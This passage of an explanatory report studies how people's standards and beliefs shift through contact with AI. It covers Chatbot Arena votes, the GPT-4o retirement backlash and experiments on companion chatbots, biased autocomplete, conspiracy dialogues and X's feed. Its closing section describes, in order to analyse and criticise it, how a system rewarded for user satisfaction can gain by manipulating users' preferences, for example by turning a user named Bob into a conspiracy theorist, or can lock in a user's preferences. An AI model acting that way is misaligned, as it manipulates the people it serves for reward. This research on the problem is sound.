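People might have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* gives a reason to think this is possible. Its experimenters randomly assigned people to an older or a newer image generator, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a picture. People using the newer generator made closer copies, but only about half of that advantage remained when the experimenters gave the newer generator the requests people had written for the older one. The rest came from people writing requests that suited the newer generator. If visitors to Chatbot Arena also adapted their requests to the newest models, those requests may have suited the older models less and less.

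The Arena records omit the text of the requests but give each one's language, length and seven labels such as "complexity" and "creativity". A single language model assigned these labels to every request by the same written criteria, so a label means the same thing in both years. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis holding these features constant, and then again for easy English requests only.

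A company can also run an unchanged model with different hidden instructions or a different limit on the length of its answers. Such changes would often affect how much the model writes, so the researchers separately analyzed models whose answers had stayed about the same length. Finally, the site's code changed 56 times during the period, and a new layout might lead people to click a different button, so they measured the rise only within the stretches between changes.

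| Test | Rise in "both are bad" votes, in points a month |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.71 |
| Features of the request and conversation held constant | 1.57 |
| Easy English requests only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Only models with steady answer length | 1.16 |
| Only within stretches between changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Only pairs with votes over at least six months | 1.10 |

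The rise is smaller in several of the strictest tests, so the true figure may be closer to one point a month than to 1.7. But Chen and colleagues found a rise in all 28 versions of their analysis. It was statistically significant in all but one, which used only a small set of frequently repeated requests.

The weakest part of this evidence is that the requests may have become harder in ways the labels don't capture, which nobody could check. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features of the requests would have to matter about 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes we assume the features of a request could explain. If we assume they could explain more, it drops to 2.7, which is still a lot but easier to imagine.

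### The same voters and new voters

Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 Chatbot Arena voters for at least a month each and found that these people's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Ratings of a product often fall because later customers are less enthusiastic than the first ones, but that can't explain a rise among the same voters. In a smaller set of 11,642 votes, where the same voter had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, though with a wide margin of error.

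Newcomers also became harsher. Chen and colleagues looked only at each voter's first recorded vote and found that people who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to do so than one in May 2023. Later newcomers may have formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using ChatGPT at work.

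Both findings are less certain than they seem because the site identifies voters by network address. Everyone at a university may count as one voter, so a voter who seems to become harsher could be different people voting at different times. Someone who voted from home in 2023 and from a new flat in 2024 counts as a newcomer, despite having a year of experience. Later newcomers may also have been different kinds of people from earlier ones.

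In the adaptation formula, each experience moves the standard a little, and the results fit this fairly well. Voters who had just seen a strong model weren't noticeably harsher in their next vote. Parducci's theory gives extra weight to the best thing a person has known, so we might expect rejections to jump whenever a new best model appeared on the site. They rose by about five points when GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, but fell slightly when an improved GPT-4 took the top place a month earlier. Longer experience does seem to matter, since in any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were more likely to reject both answers than people who had voted less. However, choosy people may be more likely to keep voting.

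### Better models and as many rejections as before

While visitors were becoming harsher on old models, the site kept adding better ones. Chen and colleagues rate the models on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The average rating of the models visitors saw rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Most of the models visitors saw in August 2024 were better than the best model on the site in May 2023.

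Despite this progress, visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and in 20.6% in August 2024. The share varied in between but never fell below 13.8%. Visitors' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved, which fits both the hedonic treadmill and Altman's remark about expectations and capabilities. If people had adapted only partially, rejections should have become rarer.

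The overall figures need some caution because they aren't corrected for the difficulty of the requests. Visitors may have been getting more out of the site by 2024 while rejecting answers just as often. The vote is also a crude measure of satisfaction, since a visitor who finds an answer barely good enough and one who finds it astonishing both vote for it. Satisfaction among people who accepted an answer could therefore have risen a great deal without showing up in the results.

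A constant share of rejections also isn't enough to support the pessimist's conclusion. In about four out of five votes, at both the start and the end of the fifteen months, visitors found at least one answer good enough. The treadmill predicts that satisfaction will fall when progress slows, and progress didn't slow during this period, so the data don't test that prediction.

The votes stop in August 2024, when the best models were much weaker than today's. At 1.71 points a month, visitors would be rejecting every answer from an average pair after about four years, so the trend can't have continued at that pace for long. The voters like comparing chatbots and probably follow AI more closely than most people, whose standards may have risen more slowly.

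The votes are also not enough to establish that better models caused the harsher judgments. The models' average rating rose so steadily that it is almost perfectly correlated with time, so anything else that grew over those months, such as press coverage of AI's mistakes, would fit the votes equally well. To settle this, Chen and colleagues suggest giving some people a stronger AI system to work with and others a weaker one, then asking everyone to judge the same saved answers.

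### A higher standard or a sharper eye

Even if experience with AI caused the harsher judgments, the votes can't show whether it raised people's standards or made them better at noticing faults. But there is separate evidence that people who use chatbots a lot notice things in AI writing that others don't.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, gave nine people 60 non-fiction articles, half by human writers and half by GPT-4o. Four readers never used language models or didn't use them for writing. They spotted 56.7% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, so they did about as well as guessing, although they felt confident. The other five often used language models for writing work. They spotted 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human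 ones, though nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, while the experienced ones knew which words AI models overuse and recognised habits such as always giving three examples or ending on a vaguely hopeful note. Someone who has read enough chatbot letters might find the padding in the schoolteacher's 2023 letter just as obvious.

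Five people is a small group, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first reader who did well. People who edit for a living may have had a good eye before they used a chatbot. But at least some of the skill seems to come from exposure to particular models. One experienced reader who had never used Anthropic's Claude did well on GPT-4o's articles, but spotted only 80% of Claude's and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles mixed in with them.

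People can recognise AI writing without disliking it, and visitors to Chatbot Arena already know that both answers come from AI. But the experienced readers often explained their verdicts by calling AI articles safe, predictable and humourless, and those are also reasons to mark a text down.

Voters' picks didn't change in 2024, which is slight evidence that their standards rose. If they had mainly become better at noticing faults, they might have picked the stronger model more often, because it presumably makes fewer mistakes. But experienced voters may mostly notice habits that all the models share. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell these explanations apart. For example, researchers could put an invented fact into a saved answer and show it to similar groups of people some years apart. If more people in the later group find the mistake, people have become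 better at noticing faults. If equally many find it but more of them reject the answer, standards have risen.

If people judge an AI more harshly because they get better at spotting its faults, a good enough model could in principle satisfy even the sharpest reader, since a text has only so many faults. But if their standard follows whatever they are used to, it can keep rising as models improve, and technology might never fully satisfy them.

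### Users who wanted the older model back

Many ChatGPT users objected when OpenAI removed an older model in August 2025, which suggests that people do not only become harsher towards older models. OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model and removed GPT-4o, which had been the standard for about fifteen months, without a notice period (Willison, 2025). Within a day or so, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users (Willison, 2025). He soon admitted that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake, in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025).

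*Three Years of r/ChatGPT (2026)*, an analysis of a large Reddit forum, classified 27.2% of posts in the week after GPT-5's release as complaints about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest on X, where one user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o, for instance in creative work, and about 27% expressed personal attachment to it.

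The complaints make more sense if we don't treat quality as a single number. Suppose a woman is used to a chatbot that scores 8 for warmth and 6 for accuracy, and its replacement scores 5 for warmth and 9 for accuracy. The new model is better for checking her tax return, but if she uses it for company in the evenings, she will say it is worse even though her standards haven't risen. Someone who believes preferences are fixed can reasonably say that she always wanted warmth and only the product changed.

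Comparisons made outside the protest suggest that GPT-4o's appeal was real but not overwhelming. At Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings of AI, evaluators who compared answers side by side slightly preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* describes a public test without model names, in which the people who shared their results were also split. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts (2026)*, people tended to prefer the older GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. An analysis of 60 of the answers suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging, which is surprising because other people later missed it for its conversation.

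So the average user may have been nearly indifferent while a minority cared very much. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and those people knew which model they were talking about. They were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and a blind vote can't measure that anger. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights.

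If the treadmill theory is right, people should get over such a loss as their standard adjusts to the new model. Most seem to have done so. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. But only paying customers could choose it, so the share among people who had the option was probably higher. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer in response to the complaints, so some people may have moved on because they got what they had missed.

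Other users remained attached to GPT-4o. A petition to save the model reportedly gathered more than 20,000 signatures (National Herald, *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, 2026). The campaign was still going eight months after the model's removal, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). One supporter was asking OpenAI to release the model's files so that people could keep it without the company's help.

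Some users mourned a model again in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 in December. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes a user who called it "the last great writing model". A handful of comments can't show how common this feeling is. Part of the reason for it may be that people notice what a model did well only when they lose it. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, many Reddit users were disappointed with it, mostly because the voice and video features that OpenAI had demonstrated weren't available yet.

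*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) classified Reddit posts about chatbots from late 2022 to late 2025 as positive, negative or neutral. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%, and Google's models also drew more criticism over time. Rising standards could explain this, but the models, the users and the companies' reputations were all changing too.

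By contrast, the share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, while the share of positive posts rose from about 20% to 35%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues link the biggest improvement to the release of Claude 4 in 2025, when Claude Code, a tool for programmers, became widely available. The people praising the models may not be the ones who had criticized them earlier. But if users' standards were rising on Reddit as they were on Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's products seem to have improved faster than those standards rose.

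## Evidence that AI systems change what their users want and believe

Blind votes and Reddit posts show that people's judgments of AI changed, but they can't show that AI caused the change. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different systems. If the groups then come to want different things, the systems caused the difference. Several teams have run such experiments with companion chatbots, writing assistants, chatbots that argue and social media feeds. Most measured wants or beliefs, and few checked later whether the change had lasted.

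### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Some people who missed GPT-4o had grown attached to it. To test whether a chatbot's friendliness causes attachment, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues built five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They trained an adjustment to the model's internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing feelings and confiding in them. Adding the adjustment made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

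In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (being driven to seek it). A smoker may crave cigarettes he hardly enjoys any more. In this report's terms, liking is close to satisfaction, and wanting is close to a preference for having more.

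After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had lost about as much appeal as the cold versions had gained. The adaptation formula predicts this pattern, since pleasant surprises and disappointments both fade as people's standards adjust. If the gap shrank at a constant rate, it shrank by about 5% per conversation. People found both versions equally helpful throughout.

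Over the same weeks, signs of wanting grew. The sadness participants reported when their conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single conversation made no detectable difference a month later. Over the weeks, however, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and the decline was fastest with the warm versions.

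The rise in sadness came mostly from the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They may have discovered an attachment that had been growing all along, or just been sorry to lose a daily routine. The cold versions may have put some people off AI companionship, in which case the 5.8-point difference overstates how much the warm ones encouraged it.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as liking their chatbot less over time while wanting it more. That figure alone means little, since about a quarter of people would fit this pattern if both trends went up or down at random. But the pattern was more common among people who used a warm version of the chatbot than a cold one. There was about one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version, and about one for every 11 among those who also discussed personal matters.

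The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but after four weeks they made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They also found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Their study compares a companion chatbot with another pastime, whereas everyone in the British trial talked to an AI. But with roughly 90 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and its main questions didn't include whether people came to want the chatbot more.

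If these findings hold up, a technology can strengthen a want while becoming worse at satisfying it, much as Galbraith feared. But 45% of the British participants came to like and want their chatbot more, and people warmed to the cold versions over time. The effects of warmth on engagement, attachment and demand for companionship peaked at half the maximum strength, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that peak. They also point out that developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, in which a warm chatbot seems more appealing than it will a month later.

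### Opinions that form during writing

Suppose the schoolteacher has to write to parents about standardised tests, which she has never thought much about. Her writing assistant keeps suggesting endings for her sentences, all in favour of the tests. She accepts some and deletes others, and by the end she thinks the tests are a fairly good idea.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that argued for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

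People could have borrowed the assistant's arguments without changing their minds about anything deeper, or learned something from them. A newer pair of experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, separates some of these possibilities. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. People whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less, so information can't be the whole explanation.

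The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the suggestions may have influenced them, though people who refuse every suggestion probably differ from those who accept some.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's view changed. People who wrote with the biased assistant shifted towards its view, while people who wrote alone didn't. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them, so asking users whether a system has changed their views may not reveal much.

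Williams-Ceci offers several explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from reading their own words. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily when the survey begins. The first two explanations fit Slovic's view that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it. If the third is right, opinions might drift back once the arguments are no longer fresh. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the writing, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

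### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Opinions about standardised testing may be easy to change because many people hold them loosely. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since believers have usually heard objections before. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes according to Neuroscience News. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. The arguments lowered people's confidence in their theory by about 20%, and the difference remained two months later.

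In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, released that September, include 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

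Other studies support the immediate effect, though they often find a smaller one. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people, 506 of whom described a conspiracy theory. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 12%, whether the researchers called the chatbot an AI or an expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a Dutch and German team, also reports a decrease. The evidence for lasting change is thinner. The two-month follow-up covered only the first experiment from 2024, which had at most 748 people, and Boissin and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs again only at the end of the conversation.

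In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what makes the conversations work by changing one ingredient at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't noticeably weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's answers. The standard conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points out of 100, but an AI that had to persuade people without facts or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about four-fifths of the effect of a whole conversation.

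These results are consistent with fixed preferences. On that view, people wanted an accurate picture of the world before and after the conversation, and the AI gave them better information. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton similarly thinks the longings that draw people to conspiracy theories remain, and he compares such a theory to junk food that leaves people hungry. Most people also kept believing. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and only 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it.

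But an AI can supply misleading arguments as easily as good ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the chatbots raised belief as well as lowering it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and trusted AI more afterward. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for it.

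User satisfaction is a poor guide here, because a person can sincerely give a high rating to a chatbot that misled her. She would probably withdraw the rating if she found out. If a developer uses such ratings to train a reward model, the system may be rewarded for misleading users.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Social media companies have for years used algorithms to choose which posts millions of people see. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with one that showed the newest posts first. The change altered how much political content these users saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

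Switching off a feed's algorithm could leave people's politics unchanged either because feeds don't influence them or because the algorithm changed people early on and the change lasted. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. About three-quarters were already using the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

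The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
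| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. A small sample can't explain the lack of significance in the second, because that comparison had about three times as many participants as the first.

A likely explanation is the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts by activists, and some users began to follow the people who wrote them. Gauthier and colleagues checked what the chronological feed would contain for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched to it. So a user who turns the algorithm off may keep seeing much of what it introduced. This would also explain why leaving Facebook altogether had some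 political effects in experiments, since people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

Users who had made an effort to avoid the algorithm by choosing the chronological feed may also react to its posts more strongly than users who never minded it. Gauthier and colleagues allowed for differences such as age and education, but couldn't rule out differences in personality. The results may be specific to X in 2023, and seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The explanation about followed accounts fits the Meta result, but nobody has tested it by switching an algorithm on for new users of Facebook or Instagram.

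If the explanation is right, removing a system may not restore people's earlier preferences. A developer who switched off a feature for a month and saw no change in users' opinions could wrongly conclude that the feature had never influenced those opinions.

### What a few weeks can show about years

After seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed, people's views on current issues were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative overall. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that such effects are conventionally considered small, but that people have used algorithmic feeds for years and researchers can rarely observe users for more than a couple of weeks.

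Whether we can estimate a year's shift by scaling up the seven-week result depends on how quickly earlier influence fades. In each of the invented cases below, the weekly amount of new influence is constant and the shift after seven weeks is 0.12.

| Share of the existing shift that fades each week | After 7 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
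| 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first case can't hold for long, because a shift of 4.5 standard deviations would make the average user more conservative than almost everyone was at the start. But we can't tell from the experiment which of the other two is closer to the truth, and one predicts twice as large a shift as the other. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same people's opinions several times while they used the feed, and again after they stopped.

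The other experiments suggest that how much an effect fades depends on what changed. The extra appeal of a warm chatbot shrank by more than half over four weeks of use. Belief in a conspiracy theory stayed lower for two months after a few minutes of conversation, perhaps because people remembered the facts or had no reason to look for new arguments. On X, an effect may hardly fade if it leads someone to follow an account that posts every day.

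Years of use could also have effects that short experiments would not detect. When researchers change one person's feed, her friends and colleagues are unaffected and may pull her back towards her old opinions. If everyone she knows uses the same system, their opinions may shift together. But people who use a system for years may also learn to discount it, and they meet competing influences that an experiment leaves out. The television studies in India and Brazil can detect such effects because whole areas received a signal, but television doesn't talk to each viewer separately.

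### Whether anyone measured values

None of these experiments measured values in the sense used here, though some researchers did ask about things that come fairly close.

| Experiment | Time with the system | Last measurement | Closest thing to a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and cold chatbots | About 20 short conversations | After four weeks | Belief that AI is conscious, which rose slightly with warm versions |
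| Companion chatbot or word games | 21 days | Day 21 | Relationships with other people, with no significant change |
| Biased autocomplete | One essay | Straight after writing | Opinions on matters such as the death penalty, which moved |
| Conspiracy dialogues of 2024 | About eight minutes | Two months later | Belief in other conspiracy theories, which fell |
| X's algorithm | Seven weeks | After seven weeks | Party loyalty and hostility to the other party, with no change |

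An opinion about the death penalty depends partly on values, but it can change while those values stay the same. Someone who thinks punishment should prevent crime may support executions until she reads that they don't deter murderers. Her values are the same, and she would change her mind again if the evidence did. As with Google Glass, we could tell that her values had changed if she also judged other things differently, such as punishments the assistant never mentioned.

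In the 2024 experiments, the effect did spread in something like this way, as the AI argued against only one theory but people also became less inclined to believe unrelated conspiracies. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study of 1,224 people by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that people who had viewed Jews unfavourably also felt better about them after the conversation. An attitude to a whole group is closer to a value than a belief about who planned an assassination is. Still, a person who disliked Jews because of a false story may always have valued fairness and been wrong about the facts.

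Research on X's algorithm gives the best evidence that shallow and deep views change differently, because the same people answered questions about both. Their views of the war in Ukraine changed, but their party loyalty didn't. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to change. The American panels described earlier showed a similar difference between views of particular leaders and views on religion or gender roles.

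*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the experiments on opinionated writing and conspiracy beliefs as evidence that AI can influence its users, then models how AI assistants might change people's values. The experiments support the claim about influence well. It is reasonable to guess that AI could also change values, since a person who keeps changing her opinions in one direction may eventually see the world differently, but no experiment described here has followed anyone long enough to observe this.

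The experimenters may also have studied the wrong age groups. In the American panels, some views kept changing only among young people, but the average participant was about fifty in the X study and about forty in *Just the Facts*. Kirk and colleagues mention reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, but all 3,534 people in their own trials were adults.

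## What goes wrong when an AI system assumes preferences stay fixed

A system rewarded for satisfying people can earn more reward either by raising the quality *q* of what they get or by lowering their standard *r*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that a system rewarded for people's future satisfaction gains by making them easier to satisfy. This can happen without its developers intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward.

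Russell thought social media feeds already work this way. A feed rewarded for clicks does better with predictable users, and he suggested that people with more extreme political views click more predictably, so the feed would get more clicks by making users more extreme. That may happen, but there is little evidence for it. The experiment on X described earlier found that an algorithm changed some users' opinions, but not whether those users became easier to predict. A much simpler way for a feed to get more clicks is to show people what they already like. Russell's argument is stronger as a claim about what training rewards than as a claim about what feeds have done to users.

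### A reward function that depends on the person's state

The usual training objective, with its single unchanging reward function *R*, belongs to a standard model called a *Markov decision process*, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and on what the system does. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, add one thing to this model. It is the person's *cognitive state* θ (theta), which covers everything inside her that affects her judgments, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. The reward for a step becomes

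*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θ),

the score that a person in state θ would give to that step. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the person may judge the same thing differently at step fifty than she did at step one.

The scores are those the best available learning method would produce if developers applied it to her in that state, so they reflect her misunderstandings and bad days. People who believe preferences are fixed can accept this, because the scores a machine can learn from her will change even if her deepest wants never have. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could recover one true set of underlying preferences, partly because of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

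A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation. If one policy is best by the scores of every state the person could reach, it doesn't matter which state's scores the developers use. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the setting *normatively ambiguous*. Developers then have to decide which version of the person the system should serve, and asking her won't settle it, because her answer depends on her state.

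An engineer can treat θ as one more fact about the world, include it in *s*, and keep a single reward function that takes the person's mood into account, but she still has to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any chosen objective, a fixed reward function with the whole history among its inputs gives the same best policies. If the engineer sums the scores in the usual way, she has chosen to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, perhaps without noticing that there were alternatives.

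### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, at each step an AI system can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Each version of Bob has a firm view of what the system should do, even when he is the other version.

| | Score if the system does nothing | Score if it exposes him |
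|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The best policy for natural Bob is never to expose him, but the best policy for Bob the conspiracy theorist is always to expose him, so the setting is normatively ambiguous. If developers train the system to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, the first exposure lowers the total by 100, because natural Bob judges it. Each later exposure raises the total by 100, because Bob is by then a conspiracy theorist.

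| Number of steps | Total if the system never exposes him | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over *H* steps, exposure earns 100*H* − 200 and inaction earns 10*H*, so exposure pays once the system plans at least three steps ahead. (One table in the paper's appendix lists it as worthwhile at any length, which doesn't fit these scores.)

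Making natural Bob object more strongly only postpones the problem. If he scored the first exposure at −10,000, exposing him would still raise the total score from the 113th step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person has two possible states and can't go back after changing. If the scores she gives would be higher on average in the long run after changing than she would give unchanged under any policy, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her, because the initial loss happens once and the gain continues indefinitely.

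Carroll and colleagues argue that adding the two Bobs' scores treats their points as comparable, and nothing guarantees that they are. This is their reply to anyone who defends the objective by saying that, if the scores are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob could exaggerate his objection to prevent his conversion, but the other Bob could then exaggerate his approval, with no natural place to stop.

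They also give an example in which adding up a person's scores over time favors something she never wants. In her natural state, a woman scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she is more cheerful about everything and scores them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone totals 15, but influencing her twice and then leaving her alone gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system trained to maximize the sum would therefore influence her, though both versions of her would rather it didn't.

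Influence is not always bad, which makes the objective harder to fix. The appendix has another example with exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she is energised, she is glad of it and wants the nudges to continue. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule that looks only at the scores can do both, so someone has to decide which changes are acceptable.

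### Derek and the risk of serving first wishes

One fix is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. The system then gets no reward just for making her easier to please. On one reading, developers do roughly this if they learn a reward model once and then train a system against it over long conversations.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike it and score each step of that life at −10. A system trained on his initial scores will still push him into poetry and keep him there, because those scores favor it. His preferences change because he becomes a poet, even though the system was never rewarded for changing them.

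Some people will think the assistant treated Derek well, at least at first. He knew that poetry might make him unhappy, and people are entitled to choose hard lives. The case is more disturbing if he asks to stop after a year and the system keeps encouraging him because his current wishes don't count towards its reward.

In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, aims for two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, the amount he originally wanted, so the outcome gets a perfect score by his initial preferences. But he is still one unit short of his new target and is also anxious, so he rates his situation at −5, compared with −1 before the system intervened.

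Serving initial preferences can also cause *lock-in*, in which a system maintains preferences that people would otherwise have lost. Suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned his preferences. The system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifted back to his natural state, it would convert him again. Collecting new judgments every few months might not help, because Bob would keep telling developers that he likes conspiracy theories.

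An AI system can lock in a person's current preferences without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing a cooking game. The player enjoys delivering finished dishes and doesn't yet enjoy carrying onions to the pot, but people in this game come to like whatever they do. If she carried an onion, she would begin to enjoy it and would spend less time on dishes. A robot trained on her initial tastes would therefore have an incentive to block her from the onions, even when carrying one would improve their score.

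### Eight objectives compared

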